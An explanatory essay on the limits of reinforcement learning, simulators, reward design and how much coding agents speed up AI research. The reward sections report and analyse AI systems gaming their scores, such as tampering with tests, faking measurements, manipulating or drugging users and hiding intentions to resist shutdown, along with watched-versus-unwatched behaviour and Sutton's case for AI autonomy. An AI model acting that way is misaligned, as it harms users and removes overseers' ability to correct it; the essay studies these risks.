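A learner that almost always fails or almost always succeeds gets little information from most attempts. At a success rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 999 in 1,000, an attempt provides only 0.011 bits on average. Counting successes and failures is therefore a slow way to turn a good system into a very reliable one.

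Self-play keeps AlphaZero near the top row, because it beats a copy of itself about half the time. Tree search adds much more information. A Go player has at most 362 options, including passing, and identifying one takes up to 8.5 bits. Over 200 moves, the search's recommendations could contain up to 1,700 bits, compared with one bit for the result. The search only works out the consequences of the rules, but it puts them into a form the network can learn from. It couldn't do this without a simulator.

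Language models get far less information per token when they learn from a single pass or fail than they do in pretraining. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether the answer was right, and on long software tasks it may write a million. A pass or fail gives at most 1 bit, so the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token in the first case and 0.000001 in the second.

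Ord recognises that these are only upper limits, and that some information is more useful than the rest. For example, knowing whether a plan worked is much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Designers can also give partial credit, which may give the model more information than a pass or fail.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts more emphasis on how much the two kinds of information differ in value. Pretraining provides a lot of information, but most of it is about how to predict text, while the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about success at the task. This would explain why a pretrained model can improve a lot in as few as ten training steps, and why training a model to imitate its own successful solutions works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives it a signal for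 every token.

With DeepSeek's batches of 512 attempts, ten training steps take 5,120 attempts. If each attempt took a week, about 100 sites could finish them in a year, which a large company could arrange. But this works only if the model is already close to being able to do the task. According to the same essay, reinforcement learning can't provide enough information to learn something like language from scratch. That is a serious problem for Silver's plan to do without human data, unless his systems get much more information from each experience than a pass or fail.

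### Whether more computing makes up for it

Ord also used charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models to estimate how quickly reinforcement learning improves with more computing power, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* Letting a model think for 100 times longer raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training.

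Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. By October 2025, companies had already increased reinforcement learning by about that much, but they had started from so little that the total cost of training had at most doubled. Once reinforcement learning used as much computing as pretraining, another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost by 5.5. He concluded that cheap progress from scaling up reinforcement learning was nearly over.

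Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Companies have probably also found better methods and training tasks since those early models. Progress in 2026 suggests that Ord was too pessimistic about what further training could achieve, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

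There is better evidence from experiments with published details. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, mostly in mathematics. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the computing used so far. C_mid is the amount of computing that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1 reaches 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million. The first tenfold increase in computing adds 16 points and the second adds only 3.

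In one test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models also had higher ceilings. But in these experiments, more computing meant going over the same 53,000 or so problems again. We can therefore learn from the curve how much a model can get out of a fixed set of problems, but very little about what it could do with a steady supply of new ones.

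Predictable curves help the direct route because people can choose a design without trying every version at full size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings also change predictably with the amount of computing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that people can forecast a model's score after reinforcement learning from how well it predicted text beforehand.

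Practice in one field doesn't reliably substitute for practice in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one got better and the other got worse. Each run used 1.6 million attempts. If each attempt were a real-world trial that took a week, running them one after another would take about 31,000 years.

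This may happen because training makes a model favour certain strategies. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model would then improve in other subjects where the favoured strategies work, but get worse where they displace strategies it needs. Ord mentions a similar disappointment at DeepMind, where training a program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. A general system would probably need to gather experience separately in a great many fields.

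### Software as a place to practise

Software is the easiest part of the world for an AI to practise on, because a program can run the same way in training as it does for a customer. A company can also run thousands of copies of the program and reset them after every mistake.

Live websites are less convenient. Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Grounded Scaling* that these sites are designed for people, who don't much mind if a search engine shuffles its results or a page loads slowly. An AI that has to find a supplier, compare prices, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery must get all six steps right. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 53% of the time, and at 80% per step that falls to 26%.

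These figures are for an AI that never retries a failed step. If it can notice a failure and repeat the step once, each step works 99% of the time and the whole task 94%. By Ding and Wang's own formula, the learner loses only a fifth of its experience if a website responds correctly 80% of the time. Unreliable websites therefore make long tasks difficult but do little to stop a system from learning the individual steps.

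Ding and Wang predict that real marketplaces, where people can check whether a payment cleared or a parcel arrived, will be better training grounds than simulations. They work for Alibaba, which owns some of the world's largest marketplaces. They propose experiments but don't report any. Their prediction is still plausible for commerce, because a marketplace contains facts about buyers and sellers that a simulator's designer wouldn't know to include.

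### From simulators to robots

Robots break when they fall over and can only practise in real time, so engineers often train them in simulators. One example is the robot hand that Silver and Sutton mention, which OpenAI trained in 2019 to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Its network got the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program calculated which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to move the fingers.

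OpenAI's engineers knew their simulator was wrong in detail, so they kept varying the friction, the size of the cube and other properties. A network that copes with thousands of slightly different simulated worlds is more likely to cope with the real one. The real hand solved the cube about 60% of the time after easier scrambles and 20% of the time after the hardest ones. This was impressive, but far less reliable than AlphaZero, which practised on exactly the game it would play.

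A system can also build its own simulator. Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a world model from the results of its actions, then practises inside that model. In 2022, a four-legged robot using Dreamer learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real-world practice, without a human-made simulator.

An hour is far less than 13,000 years, though walking is easier than handling a cube. Dreamer is encouraging mainly because it learns from more than success or failure. Its model has to predict what the robot's sensors will report next, so it learns from every moment of experience, much as a language model learns from every word in pretraining. This is the best answer to the one-bit problem, and it is close to what Silver, Sutton and LeCun all recommend.

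### Worlds made by a neural network

DeepMind's Genie models can generate a virtual world from a written description, without anyone programming its physics. Genie 3 appeared in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, it produces 24 images a second, each based on what has happened so far and on what the user does. DeepMind used these worlds to test SIMA, an AI agent that carries out tasks in video games and other virtual places.

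Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it added sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model divided a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. Companies could also use these simulated worlds to rehearse rare events, such as unusual traffic accidents, for which they have little real data.

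Genie 4 is still a poor replacement for AlphaZero's simulator. A week is about 5,000 times as long as two minutes. Genie 4 also runs in real time, while AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second during training. A company can run many copies at once, but each copy supplies experience no faster than the real world does.

Accuracy is a bigger worry. news.at's *Genie 4* reports that DeepMind itself says objects can change their appearance in longer sessions, and that complicated physics and exact positions remain unsolved. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* adds that a model can draw a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without getting the physics right. An AI trained in such a world might become very good at problems that exist only in that world.

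More practice can make this worse, because a learner that tries more plans is more likely to find one that its simulator greatly overrates. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 plans in a simulator. Each is really worth 50 points, but the simulator's errors randomly raise or lower each score, typically by about 10 points. The highest score will be around 82, and the learner will choose that plan although it is no better than the others. With a million plans, the highest score will be around 99, but the chosen plan will still be worth 50.

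Errors in real simulators are rarely this random, and a system can correct them by testing its highest-rated plans in the real world and updating the simulator with the results. This takes far fewer real trials than learning everything in the real world. The demonstrations of Genie 4 don't measure how much better a real robot performs after practising in it, so we can't tell from them how many real trials it saves.

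### Faster computers and slow experiments

Simulated experience becomes cheaper as computing improves. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from the past decade into a measure they call effective compute. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give

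1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase each year, or 10 billion-fold over a decade. They accept that spending may not keep growing this fast. If spending stopped growing, the increase would be about 4.5-fold a year, which is still more than 3 million-fold over a decade.

Faster computers won't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. Suppose a scientific project consists of nine weeks of thought and one week in the laboratory. If computers do the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks instead of ten, and if they do it 100 times faster, it takes 1.09 weeks. However fast they become, they can't make the project more than ten times faster without changing the experiment.

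Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck". Chemical reactions take time, and heavy objects can't move arbitrarily fast. Some things, such as new organisms and the weather, are so complicated that nobody can simulate them accurately for long. An AI could think of new laws of physics very quickly but still have to wait for somebody to test them.

A clever system could reduce the number of experiments, though. By the formula above, a test with a 50% chance of success provides up to 88 times as much information as one with a 0.1% chance, so a system can learn more by choosing tests whose results are hard to predict. Good scientists already do this, and they measure many things at once instead of recording only a pass or a fail. People also become experts after a few thousand weeks of life, far fewer than 4.9 million. A brain-like system, which Byrnes thinks could be trained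 on a single gaming GPU, would presumably also need far less experience than AlphaZero.

### Which fields a system could learn in simulation

A simulator is most useful where people know all the rules, or where the system can easily correct the simulator's errors. The table shows how this applies to some kinds of work.

| Field | Where a system can practise | What it still needs from the world |
|---|---|---|
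| Mathematics | With a proof checker | Almost nothing |
| Programming | On the software itself | What users want, and how live systems behave |
| Robotics and driving | In simulators and learned world models | Enough real practice to find the simulator's mistakes |
| Biology and medicine | On partial models of molecules and cells | Experiments on living things, at the speed they grow and respond |
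| Business and politics | With simulated customers and voters | The reactions of actual people |

AI has advanced fastest in the first two rows, which include much of the work of AI research. A model can't get the missing facts in the last two rows by inventing its own tasks, though human writing contains many of them. To learn the rest, a system would need either extensive access to the world or the ability to learn from a few attempts, as a good doctor or manager does.

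This limit applies to both routes to superintelligence, because people and AI systems would have to wait for the same cells to grow. AI designers could still have the advantage if they found a learning algorithm that needed less experience.

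## Can anyone write a score for real-world goals?

AlphaZero's programmers could write its score in one line, because the rules of a board game determine who won. A company that wants an AI to improve people's health or run a business has to choose something to measure, and the measurement will rarely match the goal exactly.

A crude score might be enough to make a system intelligent, even if making it useful or safe takes a much better one.

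### One simple reward in a rich world

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that a crude score can produce intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that perception, memory, language, social skill and perhaps every other part of intelligence could develop because they help an agent get more of a single reward.

Silver and colleagues' first example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, carry them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Nobody has to reward memory or deception separately. Another example is a machine that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It could start by learning to find beaches, then study the tides, persuade people to help, invent better tools and eventually run a pebble company. They conclude that the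 choice of reward may not matter much, because the world is complicated enough to make almost any goal demanding.

AlphaZero is their small-scale evidence. Go programmers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble combining the results. AlphaZero learned all of them together by trying to win.

A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complained that no specific evidence was offered for it. This is a fair worry, because squirrels have pursued food in a rich world for millions of years without inventing machines to harvest nuts. Silver and colleagues can answer that a squirrel's brain is too limited, since their hypothesis is about agents that are good at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". But then the hypothesis offers little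 guidance on how to build such an agent, which is the hard part of the direct route.

Evolution is better evidence, because selection for a simple measure, reproductive success, eventually produced people. It is also a warning, because people don't try to have as many children as possible. They want things that used to lead to children, such as sex and good food, and they invented contraception.

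Another objection is that a single number contains too little information to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn by predicting its future observations and rewards, and by watching other agents. They don't promise that this would make learning fast. Even if the hypothesis is true, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might need far more experience than anyone could give it.

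### Whether every goal fits into one number

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is easy to confuse with an older one about whether people can express what they want as a score. The slides *Reward 2022* (2022) describe Sutton's 2004 proposal that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities an agent would develop while pursuing a score, whether or not anybody wants the result.

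Even a clear goal can be awkward to express as a score. Suppose a hotel wants a robot to greet its two guests in the same way, with either two bows or two waves. No score that rates each greeting separately can express this. The second guest's bow would have to score more than a wave for two bows to beat a bow and then a wave, but less than a wave for two waves to beat a wave and then a bow. The hotel can fix this by letting the score depend on what the robot did earlier, which Silver and colleagues' definition of reward allows.

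Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object to using a single number (a scalar) as the reward if the system is supposed to do what people want. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps several scores separate. Suppose one business plan scores 9 for profit and 1 for safety, while another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 10 to 9, but an owner who sees them separately can reject any plan with a safety score below 3.

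Subtracting 100 points from unsafe plans could produce the same choice with a single score. Silver and colleagues point out that one reward can combine several objectives and include an aversion to risk. But with a single score, somebody has to settle the trade-off in advance, whereas separate scores make it easier to change later. Neither method helps if the safety score is wrong.

### A score that adapts to the user

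By 2025 Silver and Sutton accepted that pursuing one fixed reward didn't look like a good way to build an assistant that people can direct. They proposed using a second neural network to produce the reward. It would combine the system's interactions with the user and measurements from the world into one number, depending on what the user asked for. If the user asked to improve their fitness, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps.

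The user would also say how satisfied they are, and the second network would change the combination in response. The assistant would try to raise the current score in an inner loop, while the second network adjusts the score in an outer loop so that pursuing it leads to satisfied users. A few opinions from the user could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the appeal and the weakness of this approach. At first, the score gives 1 point for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, 2 points for each extra hour of sleep a night and 1 point for each extra thousand steps a day. The assistant considers three plans.

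| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | First score | Score after the user complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go running | 4 | 0.5 hours | 3,000 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Drum in the evenings, which the tracker counts as steps | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Take sleeping tablets | 2 | 3 hours | −1,000 | 7 | 7.75 |

The assistant first recommends drumming, because it earns 12 points. The user doesn't get fitter and complains, so the scoring network cuts the value of a thousand steps to a quarter of a point. Drumming now scores 3, but running's score falls too, and the plan with the highest score is now sleeping tablets.

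The user can complain again, and after enough rounds the score may be quite good, which would be an improvement on a fixed score. But this works only for faults the user notices. If the tablets make the user feel rested, the satisfaction ratings will go up, and the outer loop will count the plan as a success.

Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth. In their version, people would show concern long before that, and the AI would change its reward. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

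### Byrnes's criticism

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail.

He argues that a very capable assistant would have many more ways to raise its score than its designers had in mind. It could fake the step count, drug the user to make them sleep longer, or force them to exercise. An assistant rewarded for a student's Spanish results in five years could bribe the examiner. It might also gather as much money as possible first, since money is useful for almost any goal.

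Adjusting the score doesn't solve this, because the user's satisfaction is one more measurement that a system can raise if it can pressure or manipulate the user. Byrnes imagines a scoring network that chooses how much weight to give each of 100 signals. If every combination of those signals would lead a powerful system to do something terrible, no method of choosing among them would help.

That "if" is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends on how powerful the system is. A phone app can't force anyone to run, so a rough score, corrected when users complain, may be enough. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. When a system misbehaves, engineers switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such a system would treat being switched off as an obstacle to its goal, and might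 hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

Even a perfect score would leave a second problem. These systems choose plans using a learned forecast of future reward, like the V in temporal difference learning, and the forecast can be wrong about plans the system has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries an addictive drug because they have learned to see addiction as bad, even though their brain would reward taking it. Some people take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. That is admirable in a person, but in an AI system it means that the programmer who writes the reward can't be sure what goals the system will end up with.

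Byrnes worries less about ordinary language models because they learn much of their behaviour from human writing, and most people are reasonably kind. A system that learned only from its own experience would not pick up kindness this way. If he is right, the score matters much more for a system built without human data, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans to build.

### How Silver and Sutton respond

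In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't "want to claim that we have the answers" and that an enormous amount of research remained. He again suggested that a system could notice people's distress and change course. This is a sensible answer for a system that people can still correct, but it doesn't address Byrnes's case, in which the system gains by controlling the signs of distress.

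After founding Ineffable Intelligence, Silver gave another answer. He told WIRED that training in simulations will help because people can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Watching should catch a lot of bad behaviour, but it is less useful against an agent that can tell it is being watched, or one that would behave badly only with power it never had in the simulation.

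The company can't avoid the problem by giving up human data, because somebody there will still have to decide what counts as success in its simulated worlds.

Sutton disagrees with Byrnes more fundamentally. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton himself predicts what future AIs will be able to do, so he can't dismiss predictions about what they will want. Sutton also doubts that people should always stay in control. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. On that view, an AI that stops following its users' wishes isn't necessarily a failure.

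### AI judges and written rubrics

AI laboratories already have to score essays, advice and other work that no program can check. They often use a judge, a second AI that reads an answer and scores it. Chu and colleagues describe using such judges as the standard way to train language models on this kind of work.

The usual way to train a judge is to show it pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The judge gives each answer a score, and a formula turns the difference into a probability:

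P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the judge assigns a probability of 0.73 to A being better. Training then applies a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the judge assigned to the answer labeled better. The penalty is 0.31 if that answer is A, and 1.31 if it is B, which had a probability of only 0.27. Over many pairs, the judge learns to rank answers in roughly the same order as the people or rules that produced the labels.

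A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain, with points for each item. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and take away 3 for a confident diagnosis. The judge can then answer several narrow questions instead of deciding whether the whole answer is "good".

Rubrics partly answer Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects the failures of older reinforcement learning to return because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. A language model that grades with a rubric is a reward function in ordinary language, and it can draw on everything it has learned about what people mean. Byrnes replies that adding a learned component changes how a system can exploit its score but doesn't prevent the exploitation. For example, a model may learn to mention every item on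 the rubric without giving useful advice.

Both methods also count as prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's standard, because the judge scores the advice before anyone has followed it. A hospital could instead measure what happened to the patients, but it would have to wait for the results.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from a judge carries over to other work. Chu and colleagues' J-Zero, which learned from a judge, beat rival systems by an average of 8.0 points on three open-ended tests and by 4.2 points on eleven tests with checkable answers. The second result is more convincing, because a model can't do well on those tests just by pleasing a judge. But most of the eleven tests covered mathematics and similar reasoning, so they don't show that a judge could teach a model to run a company.

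A judge that improves along with the model it scores, as J-Zero's did, would be very useful for building a superintelligence, but only if something outside the judge keeps it accurate.

### How systems exploit their scores

Systems can exploit a score without being very intelligent. In a boat-racing game, one program went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. More capable systems can find exploits that are harder to spot. Byrnes points out that a system rewarded for code that passes tests may be able to get a perfect score by tampering with the tests.

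When a reader asked in April 2025 about signs of cheating in language models, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a "minor problem in the training setup" that companies would probably soon correct. But he also saw small and increasing amounts of "sociopathic behavior" as companies relied more on reinforcement learning to make language models capable. He expects future systems to rely on reinforcement learning far more.

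Cheating could be harder to detect in groups of agents. If agents copied cheats that had worked for others, testing each agent alone would understate how much the group cheats. This matters for automated AI research, which would probably rely on large groups of agents.

### Whether a flawed score would prevent superintelligence

If the reward-is-enough hypothesis is right, a score can produce intelligence without expressing what people want, but it has to be hard to cheat. A system rewarded for collecting pebbles no longer needs to learn about tides or tools if it finds a way to raise its count without collecting any. AlphaZero couldn't cheat this way because it could score a win only by winning the game.

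Engineers can usually fix an exploit once they see it, and companies want them to, since a system that cheats at its work is hard to sell. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect the lack of a safe reward to stop anyone from building powerful systems. In 2026, checking proofs helped AI solve famous math problems, which fits his view because a proof's validity has nothing to do with whether the system cares about people.

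Flawed scores are a bigger obstacle where people can't tell good work from bad, or can tell only years later. A system might become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain ordinary at diplomacy or long-term planning, much as Reed predicts for tasks that nobody can measure well. It would not yet be a superintelligence, but it could still become one if skills learned under good scores carry over to these other tasks, or if it learns from outcomes in the world.

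### Whether it would make the result dangerous

The reader who wrote to Byrnes suggested that perhaps nobody can build an extremely capable system without first learning how to stop it from exploiting its score, and that the same tools would then help to make it safe. This could be partly true, since cheating does get in the way of learning. But developers need to remove only the cheating that spoils the training or that customers notice, so they would not need to fix a system that behaves well whenever someone checks, even if it cheats at other times.

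An error in the fitness score could be a minor nuisance during development, when the assistant can only make suggestions. The same error could do serious harm later if the assistant controls money, laboratories and copies of itself, and no programmer can revise the score in time.

One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results, so that a system has less reason to gather power for later. DeepMind researchers have studied one such method, MONA, which is meant to discourage long-term strategies that people don't understand, but Silver and Sutton want systems to discover such strategies. Byrnes thinks, with regret, that MONA is too limiting and that general intelligence probably needs long-term goals. He believes there is probably a reward that would make a superhuman system care about people, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

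## How much do AI coding assistants speed up AI research?

On the direct route, people come up with the ideas and AI helps carry them out. Byrnes compares this help to PyTorch, but a coding assistant, unlike PyTorch, can also suggest what to try next. If its suggestions come to matter more than the researchers' own ideas, the work has moved to the indirect route.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its specialists who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining specialists said they had worked out some of the design with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than the models at picking ideas worth pursuing, but wasn't at all sure how long that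 would last.

So in autumn 2026 OpenAI was still mostly on the direct route. On that route, AI coding assistants mainly affect the speed of research, and that effect is hard to measure.

### Why faster coding isn't faster research

In a hypothetical ten-week research project, researchers might spend one week choosing ideas, four writing code, one and a half setting up and running experiments, one and a half reading the results, and two waiting for chips. The stages are real, but the durations are invented.

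If an assistant makes coding ten times faster, the four weeks shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 6.4 weeks. It goes about 1.6 times faster. In general, if a task takes a share f of the time and becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / k)

Suppose coding takes up four weeks of a ten-week project. An assistant that makes coding ten times faster would shorten the project to 6.4 weeks. A better assistant would hardly help, because the project would take six weeks even if coding were instant. Much larger gains would require AI to take over other stages too.

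| What AI makes ten times faster | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.4 weeks | 1.6 |
| Coding, running experiments and reading results | 3.7 weeks | 2.7 |
| All of these and choosing ideas | 2.8 weeks | 3.6 |

If all four became instant, the project would still spend two weeks waiting for chips, so the limit is five times.

The calculation leaves out the time spent checking the assistant's code. If the researcher spends a week reviewing and correcting it, the speed-up in the first row drops from 1.6 to less than 1.4. The calculation also assumes that the wait stays the same. If every team in a company works 2.7 times faster, they send experiments to the same chips 2.7 times as often, and the queue grows. AI could shorten the queue by making the training code more efficient or, if its judgment is good enough, by choosing fewer and better experiments.

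### What the agents can do at each stage

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures on how well agents do real research work. The company estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines the company's figures with details from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

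| Stage | Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | High-level planning | Agents rarely did any |
| Writing code | Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Writing code | Environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code | Software that runs finished models for users | 25% |
| Running experiments | Launching training runs | 35% |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | 79% |
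| Reading results | Analysis | 58% |

Coding agents do worst at some kinds of coding. Software for millions of users has to fit into a large system that many people have built, whereas watching a training run for signs of trouble is a narrow job. According to TechRadar, agents also sometimes hand over work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

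Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue against forecasts that AI will soon do tasks that take people years. Those forecasts extend trends from benchmarks, whose tasks are tidy enough to grade automatically. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is a good objection to the forecasts, but it doesn't show that progress is slow. The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If staff now hand over harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement.

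The amount of work agents do isn't a good measure of the speedup either. By October, OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, each researcher would be doing the work of nearly seven people.

The researchers value the agents at much less than that. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. Taken literally, this answer means that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is still a large effect, if the researchers are right.

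### What happened when METR ran experiments

There is good reason to doubt such opinions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

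The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a large speed-up is very unlikely. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

This was a careful experiment on a narrow question. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is more relevant now, because it reflects how people judge their own work rather than how good the tools were.

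METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. The tools had probably become more useful, but METR considers these numbers very weak evidence of how much.

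The study ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

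Programmers' choices about which tasks to submit can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. But if the programmer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no saving. The distortion in the actual experiment may have been much smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* re-analysed the data with assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, and estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%.

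METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI had made their work about three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. Both can be true because people may use AI for tasks that weren't worth the time they used to take. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in an hour instead of a day is much faster at making charts, but if the chart wasn't worth a day's work, the company hasn't gained a day's work.

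### Why the share of code that AI writes is not a speed-up

Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. This doesn't necessarily mean that people there work five times faster, even though they now write less than a fifth of the code.

The share of code an AI assistant writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a chip can run, have written nearly all such instructions for decades. Nobody thinks this made programmers infinitely productive, because programmers spend their time deciding what the program should do. Similarly, an engineer gains nothing from an assistant that writes every line if explaining the task and checking the result takes as long as writing the code would have. An assistant that writes 5% of the code could save months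 if that 5% fixes a problem nobody else could solve.

The total amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that even so, Anthropic's researchers are probably more than twice as productive. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day on code and half on everything else. In a standard economic model, where neither kind of work can fully replace the other,

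research output = √(code × other work)

If the researcher still spends half the day on each and produces eight times as much code, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The answer depends on how useful extra code is when nothing else increases. At one extreme, every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. If writing code took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day thinking and run twice as many experiments. These would need twice as much code, but the researcher would have no reason to write eight times as much. METR (2026), in its own version of Kwa's post, considers cases nearer to this extreme, in which code is a poor substitute for thought. In those cases, coding would have to be at least 23 times faster to explain an eightfold increase in code, and the time saved would still make researchers much more productive.

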